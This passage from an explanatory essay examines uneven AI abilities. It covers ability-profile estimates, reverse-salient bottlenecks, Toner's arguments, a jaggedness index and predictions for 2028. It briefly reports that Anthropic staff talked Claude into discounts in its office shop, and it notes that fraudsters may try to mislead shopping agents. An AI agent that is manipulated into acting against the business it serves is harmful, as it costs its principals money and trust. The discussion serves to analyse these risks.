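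Prunty and colleagues chose $\tau=1$ as a compromise after trying several values on simulated systems with known abilities. A value of 2 recovered those abilities slightly better on average, but 1 gave the best result for the ability recovered least accurately. They haven't yet tested whether real tasks follow the same rule.

They then applied the method to six systems from Google and OpenAI. Two language models rated how much each of 19,535 test questions demanded of 18 abilities, on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers dropped two abilities on which the raters disagreed and merged the rest into eight. They inferred each system's levels from which questions it got right. These are the averages across the six systems:

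| Ability | Estimated level | Correct answers on questions that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (facts and concepts) | 5.6 | 59% |
| Social cognition | 4.1 | 65% |
| Language | 4.0 | 59% |
| Integrating information and keeping control of a task | 3.7 | 59% |
| Episodic memory (events) | 3.2 | 56% |
| Planning and simulating actions | 2.0 | 57% |
| Instrumental reasoning (how to use actions and objects to reach a goal) | 1.2 | 57% |
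| Object permanence (keeping track of things that are out of sight) | 0.3 | 46% |

All six systems had similar profiles, with knowledge, language and social understanding near the top and planning and objects near the bottom. This resembles the gap between conversation and practical work, although the systems only answered questions.

The size of the gap is less certain. Almost every question needs language and factual knowledge, so the percentages in the last column are close together, and the estimated levels depend heavily on how the formula attributes wrong answers to each ability. Level 4 in language also isn't meant to be equivalent to level 4 in planning, so the order of the abilities depends partly on how the researchers defined the levels. No question reached level 5 in any ability, so the 5.6 for semantic memory is above any level they tested.

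Comparing systems on the same ability avoids the problem of matching levels. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 4.25 in planning, while the next-best system, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 2.37, so a weak area can evidently improve by almost two levels between closely related models. The six systems differed relatively little in knowledge and language. Object permanence and instrumental reasoning remained among the weakest abilities of both Gemini models.

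### Bottlenecks that disappear suddenly

Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the University of Pennsylvania who helped coin "jagged frontier", makes a less mathematical version of this argument in *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing). He borrows the term "reverse salient" from Thomas Hughes, a historian of electrical systems, for the one problem that holds back everything else. Once AI companies notice such a problem, they concentrate on it, and solving it can make the whole system leap forward.

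His example is slide presentations. For over a year, AI had been able to do the intellectual part of the job, reading a book and deciding what belonged on each slide. But it had to write computer code to draw the slides, and they came out dull. Then Google released Nano Banana Pro, an image generator that could put readable text in pictures, and Google's NotebookLM program could make each slide as a single image.

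Some bottlenecks don't come from a lack of ability. Mollick describes a study in which GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated twelve medical reviews in two days, which would normally take about twelve work-years. The AI couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data. These problems caused less than 1% of the errors, but they meant a person had to finish the job. An errand agent may likewise be stuck because a shop blocks it or a bank requires a signature, which a better model won't change.

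GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own context software is a newer example of a removable bottleneck. Mollick had named memory as a possible next bottleneck. The software changed how the system kept track of information, which removed most of the remaining failures without a new model.

Most errands probably have several bottlenecks, which affects when the jump comes. In OSWorld 2.0, agents forgot instructions, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check their work. Suppose each weakness independently ruins 40% of errands, so that only 22% succeed. Fixing one weakness raises the success rate to 36%, fixing two raises it to 60%, and fixing all three raises it to 100%. Each fix helps more than the one before. Users who see little benefit from the first fix may give up on agents shortly before they become useful.

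### Whether the weak areas will catch up

Toner expects AI's abilities to stay uneven for a long time, though she accepts that it may eventually beat people at most or all things. One reason she gives is that developers can easily reward correct mathematics but not good plans. Her example is arranging a child's summer, with camps of different lengths, friends who are going to some of them, and reviews to compare. This planning isn't intellectually demanding, but it is hard to define a right answer that a program could check.

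Another reason is that a lot of information never gets written down in one place. A programmer can paste a whole program into a model's input, but Toner's colleague who manages their centre's money has to use several awkward websites and guidance that may be out of date, and she has to know whom to phone for an exception. A system built to do her job might be useless at another university. Toner also thinks physical experience matters in jobs that people could mostly do from a desk, such as event planning, where it helps to walk round the venue.

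Her point about adversaries is especially relevant to errands. An agent that shops on the open web will meet sellers and criminals who profit from misleading it, a problem that an AI analysing experimental data doesn't face. Anthropic's employees talked Claude into discounts in its office shop mostly for fun, and real fraudsters would have tried harder. Fraudsters can also adapt as agents get better, so this weakness may outlast the others.

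Tomas Pueyo, a writer whose view Mollick describes, argues that unevenness may not matter for long, because human ability stays about the same while AI keeps improving. For example, if human level is 100 and AI's scores of 200 in conversation and 25 in errands both double every year, AI matches people at errands in two years, even though the gap between its two scores grows from 175 to 700. The argument fails for any ability that isn't improving, and Mollick suggests that learning permanently from experience may be one.

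Toner describes two other ways people expect the gaps to close. One is the "drop-in remote worker", an AI that could take over an employee's computer and accounts without the company changing anything. The other is automated AI research, since a system that can do research could work on whatever it is still bad at. She doesn't claim that either is impossible, but she objects that people who skip ahead to these systems ignore what happens on the way, including which abilities come first and how many years separate them.

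The two sides could at least agree on a way to measure unevenness. At Google DeepMind, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose comparing AI with people on each task. They take a model's score $x_i$, subtract the human average $\mu_i$ and divide by the human standard deviation $\sigma_i$, which measures how much people differ. They limit extreme results, for example to between −3 and 3. The "jaggedness index" is the standard deviation of the resulting scores $z_i$ over $N$ tasks:

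$$J=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)^2}$$

A model that is equally far above people at everything, or equally far below, has a $J$ of 0. In an illustration with only two tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in a mathematics contest and 1.02 below it in visual puzzles, so $J$ was 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro was above the human average in both, by 2.29 and 0.47 standard deviations, and $J$ fell to 0.91.

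The weak area may only appear to be catching up, because the mathematics contest has just 15 questions and a perfect score would be 2.5 standard deviations above average. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore had little room to improve there and a lot of room in the puzzles. The limit of 3 could have the same effect across all tasks, since a model far above people at everything would look perfectly even. The choice of tasks matters even more, because an index without household chores could fall to 0 while robots still couldn't fold a shirt. Morris and colleagues stress that the example only illustrates the method. They expect unevenness to last, but accept that a sufficiently advanced AI might learn to overcome it.

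### What would count against each model by 2028

The single-index model would be hard to defend if the Epoch index reached about 195 in September 2028, as the trend predicts, but agents still completed only a third of OSWorld 2.0's tasks. General ability would then have risen without agents getting better at long errands. Large differences between systems with the same index score would also be evidence against the model, and Li and colleagues have already found one such difference on a small scale.

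If each domain keeps doubling at its own pace, the web horizon should reach about 24 hours of human work by the end of 2028, and the simulated robot arm's should reach about six hours. These trends are based on little data, so a miss by a factor of two or three would not be a fair reason to reject the model. But if the best agents still failed most web errands that take a person two hours, the trend would be off by a factor of more than ten. If the doubling time in robotics suddenly fell from six months to one month, that would also count against the assumption that each domain keeps its own pace.

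The model in which AI speeds up research predicts that doubling times will shrink as AI does more of the work. It would look wrong if AI did most of the programming and experiments at the leading companies throughout 2027 and 2028, but progress was no faster than growth in computing power would explain. Slow progress on housework by 2028 wouldn't be enough to refute it, because building and testing robots takes time.

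To test the weakest-component model, researchers would have to keep measuring abilities separately, as Prunty and colleagues did. If AI became reliable at errands without improving at planning or memory, its strengths must have compensated for its weaknesses, contrary to the model. The model would also be less plausible if developers fixed the weaknesses that testers had identified and success on whole tasks hardly improved. Its defenders could always say that another weakness remained, but they would be more convincing if they had named it before the fix.

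Toner's expectation would be wrong if, by the end of 2028, one system could plan the summer camps, manage the university's grants and deal with dishonest sellers without anybody adapting it to each job. Pueyo's would look doubtful if an ability that errands depend on, such as learning from experience, had barely improved by then.
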